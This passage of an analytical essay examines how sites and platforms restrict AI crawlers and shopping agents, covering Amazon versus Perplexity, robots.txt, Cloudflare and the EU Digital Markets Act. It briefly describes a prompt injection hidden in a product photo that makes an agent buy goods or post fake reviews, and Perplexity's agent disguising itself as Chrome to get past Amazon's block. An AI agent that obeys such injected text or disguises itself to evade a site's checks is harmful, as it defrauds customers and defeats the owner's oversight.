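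Sites had used robots.txt to fully restrict about 5% of the text in C4, one of the three collections, mostly within one year, from 2023 to 2024. The share was about 28% among the most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The gap between 5% and 45% partly reflects confusion, since many sites set different rules in robots.txt and in their terms of service.

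Blocking has become easier since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers per page. More than a million of its customers had already chosen to block them. That count of customers can't be used to update the 2024 percentages, because Longpre and colleagues measured text.

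These counts concern training more than live use, but the same file can also exclude programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question. Amazon has used it against both kinds of program. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that Amazon added six AI crawlers to its list in August 2025, including ones from Meta, Google and Mistral. Modern Retail (2025) also reported that Amazon added the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information that November. The analyst who spotted the August change thought it came too late to stop training, because the datasets already contained Amazon's pages. A block on live fetching avoids that problem because old copies of pages don't show current prices.

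A robots.txt file is only a request, and the programs it excludes can ignore it (EMARKETER, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*). Owners who want an enforceable limit go to court. Reddit has sued companies it accuses of scraping data for Perplexity, and on 3 December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to dismiss the claims against one of them, Oxylabs (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*).

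### How competition law can reopen access

A company can normally choose whom it does business with. Competition law makes an exception when a dominant company uses its control of one market to shut rivals out of another, which is the concern in the WhatsApp cases. These cases tend to be slow because the authority has to show that the company is dominant and that its conduct harms competition.

The EU's Digital Markets Act instead sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. One rule requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI, focusing on the features available to Google's assistant, Gemini. A parallel proceeding concerns the search data that Google must share with competitors, and whether chatbot makers qualify for it.

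A phone agent may be useless without features of this kind. An assistant that can't respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps will lose to one that can, even if its model is better. Google objected that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The act lets a platform restrict access for security, but only as far as is strictly necessary, and the platform's owner has to justify the restrictions. Amazon, by contrast, claims a right to refuse agents without having to show that any particular one is unsafe.

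A rule that gives other developers' AI agents the same access as Gemini doesn't guarantee that the access is safe. If Gemini has more control over a phone than its safeguards warrant, the rule extends that control to developers whose safeguards may be worse. Google could also comply by restricting Gemini, but it would have little commercial reason to.

### Telling security from commerce

Educated Guesswork takes Amazon's security argument seriously but doubts that it explains the lawsuit. An attacker could hide a prompt injection in a product photograph on Amazon itself and make the agent buy things or post fake reviews. But flaws in ordinary browsers allow similar attacks, and Amazon isn't known for suing browser makers who are slow to fix them. Perplexity also has a partial excuse for disguising its agent as Chrome, because many sites treat unfamiliar browsers badly. Chrome's own identification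 includes the names of two rivals, Mozilla and Safari, for this reason. The excuse is much weaker for what Perplexity did after Amazon asked it to identify its agent.

Cases where security and commercial motives lead to different behaviour would be better evidence. An owner worried mainly about its customers' accounts would have little reason to block pages that anyone can read without logging in. Amazon blocks AI programs from those pages too, which suggests a commercial motive, although heavy crawling can also slow a site down. A security-minded owner would also publish the tests an agent has to pass, apply them to its own agent, and admit any outside agent that passed. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves, which is a reasonable security condition, but it says they must also respect its decision if it still refuses them.

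Amazon's own product plans also matter. In May 2026 it put its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into the search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). But Amazon had objected to Perplexity's agents a year and a half earlier, so the launch can't fully explain its opposition.

Amazon could settle much of this by comparing its own records of fraud, returns and hijacked accounts for the same customers when they shop with an agent and without one. If agent orders led to these problems five times as often, its case would be much stronger. The lawsuit may also reveal internal messages showing whether managers talked more about stolen accounts or lost advertising.

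The risk to customers' data could be real even if Amazon had a commercial motive for raising it. In late November 2026, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser recorded the address of every site they visited even after they had switched this off (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). One had used Comet for banking and the other to research a custody dispute. If the allegations are true, Amazon was right to distrust Perplexity with its customers' data.

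### Do closures protect users?

A customer who switches from Perplexity's Comet to Amazon's assistant gains some privacy. Amazon already has her address and order history, so she doesn't need to give a second company access to her account. Much of the access she would have given Perplexity goes to Amazon instead. But a malicious product listing might fool Amazon's assistant too, and Amazon has little reason to let it recommend a cheaper shop.

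Blocking an outside agent can also make its actions harder to check if it evades the block. Once Comet's agent looks like an ordinary Chrome user, Amazon can't easily apply extra checks to its orders, such as asking the customer to confirm an expensive purchase. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if doing so got them admitted and an owner could exclude them only for a specific security failure. The EU's rule for Android comes close to meeting these conditions, while Amazon's terms give developers good reason to disguise their agents.

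Slack's limits probably protect people most, because they reduce the number of places that hold a company's private messages. WhatsApp's ban protected almost nobody, since users could have the same conversation with Meta's assistant. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would help its customers, but its refusal to admit even agents that do so mainly helps Amazon.
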